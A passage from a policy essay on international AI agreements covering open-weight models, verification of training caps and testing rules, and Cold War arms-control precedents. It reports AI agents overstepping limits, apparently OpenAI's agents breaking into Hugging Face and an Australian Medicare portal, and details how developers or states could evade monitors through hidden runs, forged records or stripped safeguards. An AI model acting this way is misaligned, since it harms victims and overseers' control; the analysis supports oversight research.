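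Its broad pattern is still believable, because the Medicare case shows the same gap from the other side. A better test would give officials in all 24 countries a report about an agent like OpenAI's and have them work out whom to call.

### Open-weight models

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, which it could not have done if a hacker or a careless company had run a similar agent on downloaded weights. At best, a government could require whoever runs the copy to report breaches, but criminals will not comply.

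The laws differ sharply on what should happen before anyone downloads an open model. The EU exempts many open models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, whose developers must test them and reduce risks just as developers of closed models do. California treats open and closed models alike, so a developer can publish its report and then release the weights. China's generative AI measures don't cover a developer that only publishes weights for people abroad, and the State Council's plan for the economy promotes open-source AI. Washington also has mixed aims. Its 2025 Action Plan encourages American companies to release open models, while Bessent presents dangerous Chinese ones as a tool for hackers.

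A common rule is hardest to write for open-weight models. A ban on releasing the most capable ones would fall mainly on Chinese developers and benefit American companies that sell access to closed models, so Beijing would have good reason to see it as a trade barrier. A rule covering only closed models would fall mainly on American companies, and a terrorist could avoid it by downloading an open-weight model.

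There is also a serious safety argument for openness, which is that researchers outside the big companies can study the inside of an open-weight model to look for deception and other warning signs of loss of control. The argument is weaker for misuse, because people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by retraining it, often cheaply. Two governments that weigh these dangers differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same release, even if they agreed on the facts.

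The further open models lag behind closed ones, the longer a safeguard on closed models would hold. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated that open-weight models from any country were only about three months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

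In September 2026, OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities for a small group of testers. If those gaps also applied to this model, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between December 2026 and May 2027, or in November 2027 if the longest gap in Epoch's record recurred. OpenAI's restrictions would then no longer protect anyone from hackers who could run the open model.

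That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The gaps come from general measures of ability, and a developer can train a model to do well on public tests without matching a rival at hacking or biology. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, though a criminal can rent it. On the other hand, all three estimates predate the models of mid-2026, and a single unusually good release could close the gap faster than average.

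A delay of a few months, like the American lead, helps defenders repair software but does much less against biological weapons. A common rule on biological misuse would have to cover open-weight models before their release, while their developers can still withhold them.

As a compromise, the World Internet Conference suggests that developers release open models in phases, according to their capabilities and the risk of misuse, and keep records of how others use and redistribute them. Criminals could easily avoid being recorded. But phased release would let outside testers try a model before everyone could download it, and Zhipu has already released one model in stages. China could require phased release for its most capable models without banning open release, and the United States could accept the same requirement for its own.

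## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A phased release would be easy to check, because anyone can see when a model's weights appear online. Most other proposed rules concern what happens inside data centres, where companies have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and training code and users' conversations are sensitive too. Each government will therefore want proof that the other is complying, while revealing as little as possible about its own companies.

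### What inspectors would need to know

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors have to find a country's AI chips and work out what those chips computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this into four questions. Did the company do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did its known data centres do anything else? Is anyone running a hidden data centre? A cheat needs to get past only one check and will pick the weakest, so strengthening the others adds little.

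Most of the team works at RAND, an American research institute. Their working paper drew on interviews with 18 experts but had not yet gone through formal peer review. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

A rule that developers must test a model before release requires less inspection. Inspectors can ignore most of the country's chips, but they must confirm that customers get the same model that passed the test. The developer will not want to reveal its weights, and the inspectors will not want to reveal test questions that the developer could use to train the model to pass.

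An inspector can test a safeguard against misuse, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, by opening an account and asking those questions. But Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise the inspector and cheat on the test. The inspector also cannot use a public account to check copies of the model that an army or intelligence service runs in private.

A limit on internal use is harder to check because there are no customers. Suppose two governments agreed that AI agents may not run experiments on new models without human approval. Inspectors would need to know what a company's agents were doing on the same chips it uses for permitted work.

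### A 29-day training run

Inspectors who visit every three months on a known date could miss a large training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. Together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The company could start the day after the inspectors leave and finish two months before they return. One surprise visit per quarter would have about a one in three chance of finding the run in progress.

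Better algorithms make this worse. They become three times as efficient each year, according to a figure MIRI's draft cites. At that rate, after two years the company could train an equally capable model in about three days, and a surprise visit would catch it about one time in 28. Or it could keep the training time at 29 days and use only 11,000 chips, which are easier to hide. The full 100,000 chips would pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

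Inspectors therefore need a continuous record that they can examine later, such as readings from a sealed electricity meter, and the record has to be precise. These chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter. If inspectors could account for 90 per cent of that, the rest would be enough for a run 30 times the size of MIRI's cap. To rule out a single run at that cap, they would have to account for 99.7 per cent. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave almost a third unexplained, although a company could spread a run over several quarters. MIRI's cap would keep new AI systems weaker than the higher cap would, but it would be much harder to verify in a large data centre.

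### Sharing a result without sharing the model

Inspectors may not need to see a model to test it. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies the computers and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected country controls the outer room, where it monitors the cables, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The company's weights and code go in, and only a short result comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", which is far too little information to reconstruct a model.

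A chip feature called Confidential Computing could do something similar without the guarded room. Both sides encrypt their data, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved, then signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that the method works between cooperating partners, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-funded government that wanted to cheat.

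The amount of secret information a test exposes also depends on who runs it. A fixed test exposes little, but a company can prepare for it. A human inspector can follow up a suspicious result, though each new question may expose more. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might one day investigate freely and then have its memory wiped. Their suggestion came a year before the Hugging Face attack, which probably made governments less willing to let a rival's AI agent examine their companies' weights.

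### Security features inside chips

Baker and colleagues identify six approaches, each of which could check compliance with a whole agreement if fully developed. The one that could reveal the most about a training run uses the AI chips themselves. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data that produced each model. Inspectors could then read the record after the 29-day run instead of being present for it.

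A country could defeat this by breaking the chip's protections or by designing a weakness into the chip. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might have to rely on chips designed by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors in Texas on chips designed by Nvidia. Such protections have a poor record. Individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed those of leading companies several times, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions.

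Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers would first have to develop designs that both sides can examine and a way to confirm that finished chips match them, perhaps by stripping sample chips layer by layer under a microscope. Chipmakers would then have to adopt the designs, perhaps with some loss of speed. Baker and colleagues give no date for this, but suggest that states could begin with simpler methods and add secure chips later.

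A more drastic version is a chip that stops working properly unless it regularly receives a licence. This would help against hidden data centres, because smuggled chips would soon become useless. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's computers, as with the kill switches in Plan A. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger.

### Devices attached to the chips

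Inspectors could attach their own equipment instead of relying on the other side's chips. One option is a network tap, which copies a sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the company said it was running. If a company said it was running customer service but was secretly training a model, the pattern of traffic would not match its claim.

A company might hide work from a network tap by encrypting the traffic or by keeping the work inside a group of chips that the tap does not cover. A tap between individual chips would capture the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit one. A tap between servers is easier to install but captures less. Even between servers, the traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap could keep only samples. Nobody has yet solved the main software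 problem, which is to prove from such samples that a data centre ran the declared program and nothing else.

Another option is to measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside. Inspectors would also repeat random pieces of the declared training run on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. If they matched but the declared work explained only half of the electricity used, inspectors would ask about the rest.

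A company could try to evade the sensors by declaring work it never did. For example, it could claim to have run the same calculation twice and use the spare time for a secret model. It could also forge training records that survive a spot check, or run its declared work more efficiently than inspectors thought possible. Programs can use from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's capacity, so electricity use alone is only a rough guide to how much computing was done. The sensors would therefore work better for checking a high cap than a low one.

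Researchers still have to find reliable tests for forged records and better ways to predict how much power a given program should use. Keeping the margin of error small might also require making millions of sensors, close to one for every AI chip. Each side would want to take apart some of the other's devices to check that they were not built for spying.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one protective device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device would contain a secure processor that could, for instance, save snapshots of a chip's memory. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for this type of device in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025.

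Taps and sensors also work only where inspectors have installed them. To find hidden data centres, inspectors would have to track random samples of chips from factory to scrapyard. That is feasible for new chips, but millions of older ones have already been sold, some through smugglers.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The other three approaches rely on people and need little new technology. Meta's paper on Llama 3 listed 529 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, probably not counting builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Any of these people might notice a secret project.

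Under a whistleblower programme, staff could report violations privately to the inspectors. A government might watch their phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues propose that every relevant employee regularly visit the inspectors' office, whether or not they have anything to report. The employer would not know who had reported a violation. The programme could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. It would fail if only a small, loyal group knew about the violation. It is also likely to work less well in a country where talking to foreign inspectors is seen as treason, even if the agreement allows it.

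Interviews could reveal violations that employees intend to hide. Inspectors would ask many employees about the same events and look for contradictions. To protect trade secrets, both governments would agree on the topics in advance. A well-rehearsed group could still lie successfully. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

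Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other state's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages and breaking into computers, as they already do. A smaller country without such agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source. Spying also protects secrets least of the six approaches, since an agency that breaks into a laboratory to check on a treaty can also steal the model.

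All three are the natural first choice because states could start them with relatively little preparation. They also strengthen the technical methods, since a country that wants to tamper with thousands of sensors needs people to do it. But they become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work. A secret project with ten employees and many AI agents would have far fewer potential whistleblowers than Gemini had.

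### Inspectors in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. A chip that securely proves its own location may be years away, but an inspector can walk into a data centre today, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. They think that countries with the political will could verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon.

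One promising way to enforce a cap on training is to restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions in text requires much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The company could still serve customers, and inspectors would never need to see its code.

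This works well in the earlier example. A single group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about seven years even if algorithms became nine times as efficient. But it would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months, so a cap that low would require smaller groups or regular checks of what each group was doing. The method also suits a complete halt better than a rule that allows new models after testing, because it blocks permitted training too.

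Inspectors who visit a data centre learn how it is built and guarded, and the host government may suspect them of planning sabotage. Relying on inspectors rather than technology means revealing more information, and revealing it sooner. Governments might accept that if they are frightened enough, but the United States and China have not yet offered each other any visits.

### Checking a ban on research

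A cap on training becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions or make violations less likely. Scher is also the lead author on MIRI's draft, so he has an interest in showing that it could work, but he says he is uncertain how easy verification would be.

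Eight of the 28 measures, including whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations, deal with secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Another five concern the use of known chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 support compliance without checking it, for example by educating researchers about the rules. Scher also includes lie detectors. He acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

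Governments could already check compliance through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They could also require five or more employees from different departments to sign regular statements that no banned research is under way, though Scher admits that this would not stop a skilled adversary. Full-time auditors inside companies would be more effective, and would have much the same access as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

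He considers automated methods the most useful for declared organisations. An AI system would read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the rest. This could protect secrets well, but inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on what chips are doing among the methods that need significant research.

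Small experiments are the main difficulty in checking compliance. A study Scher cites found that researchers developed about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. Eight chips is also half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would require owners to declare.

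His answer is that inspectors at big data centres could check whether a training run used any unfamiliar method. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to use one of these centres. This is a sensible second line of defence as long as all the big data centres are known, but it would not catch a team that waits until the agreement ends to use its discovery.

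Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Most researchers and investors would probably obey such a law. But a government running a secret programme would not prosecute its own staff, and governments are the violators Washington and Beijing fear most.

### How growing computing power shortens the life of a check

A check that works on the first day of an agreement may become too slow later, even if nobody does banned research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower might then cheat by restarting in secret.

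At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated. It would move quickly at first by learning from the leader's methods, then slow down as it ran out of things to copy. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and respond. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. If it started two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

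Gan then asks whether both countries would still pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. Successful cheating is worth 3.2, but a country caught in time ends up in the open race. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With these values, cheating is no longer worthwhile once that chance reaches 32 per cent. This requires *m* × *w* to be about 0.38, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed.

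Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
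| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two countries would abandon the agreement after about 19 months, when monitoring costs as much as they gain from it. Halving the monitoring cost would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would keep them from ever signing. A two-month delay between discovering cheating and responding would shorten the agreement to 11 months. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost.

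Gan chose the values for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and they move a lot under different assumptions about risk. When the model uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement is workable only between about the sixth and tenth months. The model also assumes that briefly overtaking the leader is a decisive advantage, though in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first if it restarted on schedule.

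The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because it requires only that chips accumulate while the rules stay the same. This mechanism is a serious problem for Finke's proposed five-year limit and Plan A's five-year pause. An agreement of that length would need monitoring that improves every year, or a limit on new chips like the one MIRI's council could set.

Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the harm a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. If a government thought that harm was as large as the money it spent on monitoring, its total cost would double, and in Gan's main example it would refuse to sign. Research on guarded computing centres and Confidential Computing could reduce this harm as well as protect companies, which could affect whether an agreement lasts long enough to be worth negotiating.

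### Which rules states could check

| Rule | Possible now, if governments allow access | Needs years of work | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Counting chips, installing cameras, slowing connections, interviewing staff | Proof of what each chip computed | Small hidden clusters, especially if they train a model together |
| Test before release | Trying the public version; testing a copy the developer supplies | Proof, secure against a hostile state, that the tested and released models are the same | Abilities that the test fails to reveal |
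| Safeguard against misuse | Trying to get round the public version's filters | Proof that the filters run on every private copy | Downloaded copies |
| Limit on internal use | Auditors, interviews and company records | Automated checks on what a company's own models are doing | Behaviour that the developer has not noticed |
| Ban on research | Whistleblowers, intelligence and signed statements | Secure automated review of code and training | Experiments on a few chips |

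A cap on very large training runs is the best candidate for early verification, because such runs use many chips in a few places. Governments could begin by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in one declared data centre. Checks that developers test models before release could follow fairly soon, although Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Inspectors might therefore confirm that a developer had run the agreed test and still miss a dangerous capability.

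Misuse through downloaded weights is much harder to check. Using a model requires far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues largely exclude such small-scale use from their system, partly because checking it would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. If a government agrees to have open models tested before release, inspectors can verify the testing but not what happens to the copies people download.

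Loss of control inside a laboratory is hard to detect for the opposite reason. Inspectors may know where the chips are and who owns them and still miss the problem, because the developer has missed it too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had approved. A power meter would have shown only that the chips were busy, and OpenAI's employees could have truthfully told an interviewer that they knew of no violation. A network tap might have recorded the agents' unauthorised messages, but somebody would have had to recognise them among an enormous amount of legitimate traffic.

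Governments could more easily check what the developer does to prevent such failures. They could require it to log its agents' actions, limit the agents' internet access and review suspicious behaviour within a day. An on-site auditor could confirm all three without seeing the model's weights. In June 2026, OpenAI took weeks to find the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in its own records, and such a rule might have shortened that time.

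## What earlier security arrangements show

Requiring developers to log their agents' actions would be modest compared with most arms control treaties, but rival states have often begun with modest rules. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to warn each other and how their ships should behave at sea, while both were still deploying new nuclear weapons. Those agreements dealt with accidents and misread signals, which resemble loss of control. Other agreements were meant to stop biological and nuclear weapons from spreading, a problem closer to misuse. For each agreement, it helps to ask how governments described the threat at home, what they agreed to, how compliance was checked, and what happened next.

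### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviet government wanted.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both worried about an unintended war for years, but they described the danger differently. The official American history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) dates the Soviet concern to 1954, when Moscow proposed safeguards against surprise attack. Washington spoke more of accident and miscalculation. In 1962 both included better communication between leaders in their disarmament plans, but the Soviet Union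 would not agree to it separately from the rest of its programme. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed the link again as a step the two countries could take on their own. Moscow accepted in April 1963, to the surprise of American officials, and the two governments signed in June.

Kennedy (1963) told Americans that the hotline would reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation" and called it a first step. But the Republican Party's 1964 platform complained that the administration had opened a hotline to an enemy before one to a friend.

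The technical annex treated the two sides as equals. Each side wrote in its own language, so the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian teleprinters and received four sets of English ones. Each also supplied the coding tapes for the messages it would send. The operators could check the line by using it, so nobody had to inspect anything. They still test it every hour.

The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of their hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 19 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin in six days. Neither side had used the line in the previous three weeks, while the crisis was building. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*,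 Johnson used the line to explain why US aircraft were flying towards the ship. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop within hours, and warned of "a grave catastrophe". In response, Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

So leaders used the same line to defuse one misunderstanding and to send a threat that raised the tension. Simon and Simon also found that it worked badly for negotiation, because leaders exchanged messages faster than their diplomats could report. An AI incident channel would have the same weakness if two leaders started arguing about an intrusion before their technicians had read the logs.

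The hotline began without an agreed list of events to report. In 1962 Washington thought such a list neither necessary nor desirable, which was reasonable for a line between two leaders who could judge an emergency for themselves. Officials who handle routine AI incidents would need clearer instructions. The superpowers reached a similar conclusion in 1971, when a separate agreement on accidents listed some events they would report over the line, such as missile launches that the other side might misread.

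The United States and the Soviet Union also kept their hotline equipment up to date. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. They negotiated the upgrade between August 1983 and July 1984, one of the worst periods of the Cold War.

### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, bumped hulls and staged mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions because they stuck to practical matters and avoided political attention. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

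The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the agreement's main terms. Ships must keep a safe distance from vessels they are watching and must not simulate attacks on them or shine lights at their bridges. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet annually to review incidents. The agreement does not limit how many ships either side has or what weapons they carry.

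The US and Soviet navies had different reasons for signing the Incidents at Sea agreement. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, David Winkler's history of the agreement, the Soviets apparently feared that young, inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers. An American delegate quoted in Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) said his own side saw the agreement as technical. He thought the Soviet Navy also valued the standing it gained over the other Soviet services by dealing directly with the US Navy. Neither side had to accept the other's reasons, because the rules about distance and signals were the same for both.

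Each navy checked compliance by watching the other, and a dispute in 1980 tested the annual review. A few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight violations in one month by Soviet forces around the USS *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to observe an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the review in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer talked them out of it by arguing that the review was the place to complain about violations and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans went, but declined the more lavish social events.

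In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. That year the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that both navies had changed their practices after complaints at the reviews.

Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade but did not end. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018) notes that Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. McKinney notes that Winkler relies almost entirely on American sources, so readers can't tell whether Soviet officers thought the Americans kept the rules equally well.

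The agreement also covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The rules of behaviour did not help, because the two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there. They settled that dispute separately in 1989.

The annual INCSEA reviews outlasted the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in 2016. The two navies still met after that, as the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports. Regular contact between specialists survived political crises that might have ended a broader agreement. An AI equivalent would have engineers from both countries meet every year to review recent incidents, even when their leaders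 were not speaking.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States has had less success with China. American officials suggested a hotline in 1971, before Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing, and thought China could easily accept it. The two governments did not agree on one until 1998. That January they signed a military maritime agreement, recorded by FAS, which set up consultations but lacked detailed rules like those of 1972. Their defence ministries agreed to a separate telephone link in 2008.

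These lines have often failed in emergencies. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew landed in China, and for hours the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military talks, including those under the maritime agreement, because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, minutes after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The two militaries restored contact after Xi and Biden met that November.

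The refusals partly reflect a disagreement about what a hotline is for. American officers see it as a safety device, but Chinese officers have long complained that such devices encourage American patrols near China, which they want to stop, by making them safer. China also uses silence to show anger, and it would lose that option if it always answered the line.

Some American writers oppose closer naval rules with China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* presents two arguments against copying the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, that China has broken promises to its neighbours and that international collision rules already exist. The first is weak, since the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia four years before it signed. A better argument, suggested by the off-limits waters of 1988, is that China objects to the American ships' presence, which rules about how ships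 pass each other cannot settle.

An AI channel might avoid part of this problem. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing would have no reason to want the next such incident to be dangerous, as it might with an American patrol. But either side could still stop answering after a crisis over Taiwan or chips, so the technical staff that Triolo suggested would need a standing instruction to answer.

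### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Soviet leaders told their public that the West was using the disaster for propaganda, while Western European governments had to explain to their citizens why vegetables and milk might be unsafe. Both sides could still support a duty to warn, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed one in a television address in May.

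Governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) in September of that year, and it took effect a month later. A state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident may release radioactive material across its border and the release could matter for safety in another country. It must then provide the time, place, likely cause and expected spread, as far as it knows them, and update the information as the emergency develops. Every party must also keep a contact point available at all times.

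Several of these terms would suit AI incidents. The duty covers "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction, so a government must report accidents at private plants as well as at its own. It applies once a release is likely, even if no one has yet been harmed. A state can mark what it sends as confidential, which would help a government that has to describe a flaw in a company's software. Under a similar rule for AI, Washington would have had to tell Canberra about the Medicare breach as soon as it knew.

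The convention has weaknesses too. It provides no inspectors, and the state that has the accident decides whether the release matters to others. Parties can opt out of binding dispute settlement. These weaknesses made the convention easy to join, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

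In autumn 2017, 28 countries reported detecting a cloud of radioactive ruthenium over Europe. French and German institutes traced it to southern Russia or Kazakhstan, according to Safecast, a volunteer group that monitors radiation. Russia denied being the source. It then set up a commission to investigate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. No country has accepted responsibility. Concentrations in most of those countries were tiny, so a government could have argued that the release fell below the threshold.

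The rest of Europe knew that something had happened because radiation drifts across borders and sets off other countries' monitors, which makes a cover-up harder. A misbehaving AI agent also leaves traces, but mostly in its developer's records and its victim's server logs, and the Australian agency had not noticed them. A duty to warn about AI would therefore depend even more on the honesty of the country that knows.

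### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI misuse, and the most discouraging. In 1969 Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, telling the public that their consequences were "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". His advisers also thought that they added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The Soviet government publicly favoured a ban as a step towards disarmament. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

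The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It has no provision for inspections. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began a huge expansion of its secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military origin of the outbreak in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to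 visit each other's laboratories, but the visits soon stopped, and Russia never opened its main military sites.

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and inspectors in AI data centres would also have difficulty telling permitted work from prohibited work.

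The Biological Weapons Convention is still useful because it lets governments treat any biological weapons programme as illegal, and more than 180 countries have joined. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system. But the Soviet Union was building more biological weapons while it and the United States condemned them in the same text, which shows that a shared description of the danger guarantees little.

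### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, brought together governments with different concerns. The United States worried that many more countries, including its allies, would build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany doing so. Many countries without nuclear weapons wanted civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would eventually disarm. The treaty gave each side something it wanted, although the non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

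Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them, and they have a physical quantity to look for. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb, and it tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. If a store should hold 50 kilograms but holds only 42, the inspectors have grounds to suspect diversion.

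Inspectors can miss activity that a state has not declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking its declared material. Some of the secret work had taken place at a complex the inspectors had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

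In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed so low. American security guarantees also persuaded several allies that they did not need a bomb, and export controls made one harder to build. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to pursue disarmament. The countries that now ask for access to AI would recognise that bargain, and also the disappointment over disarmament.

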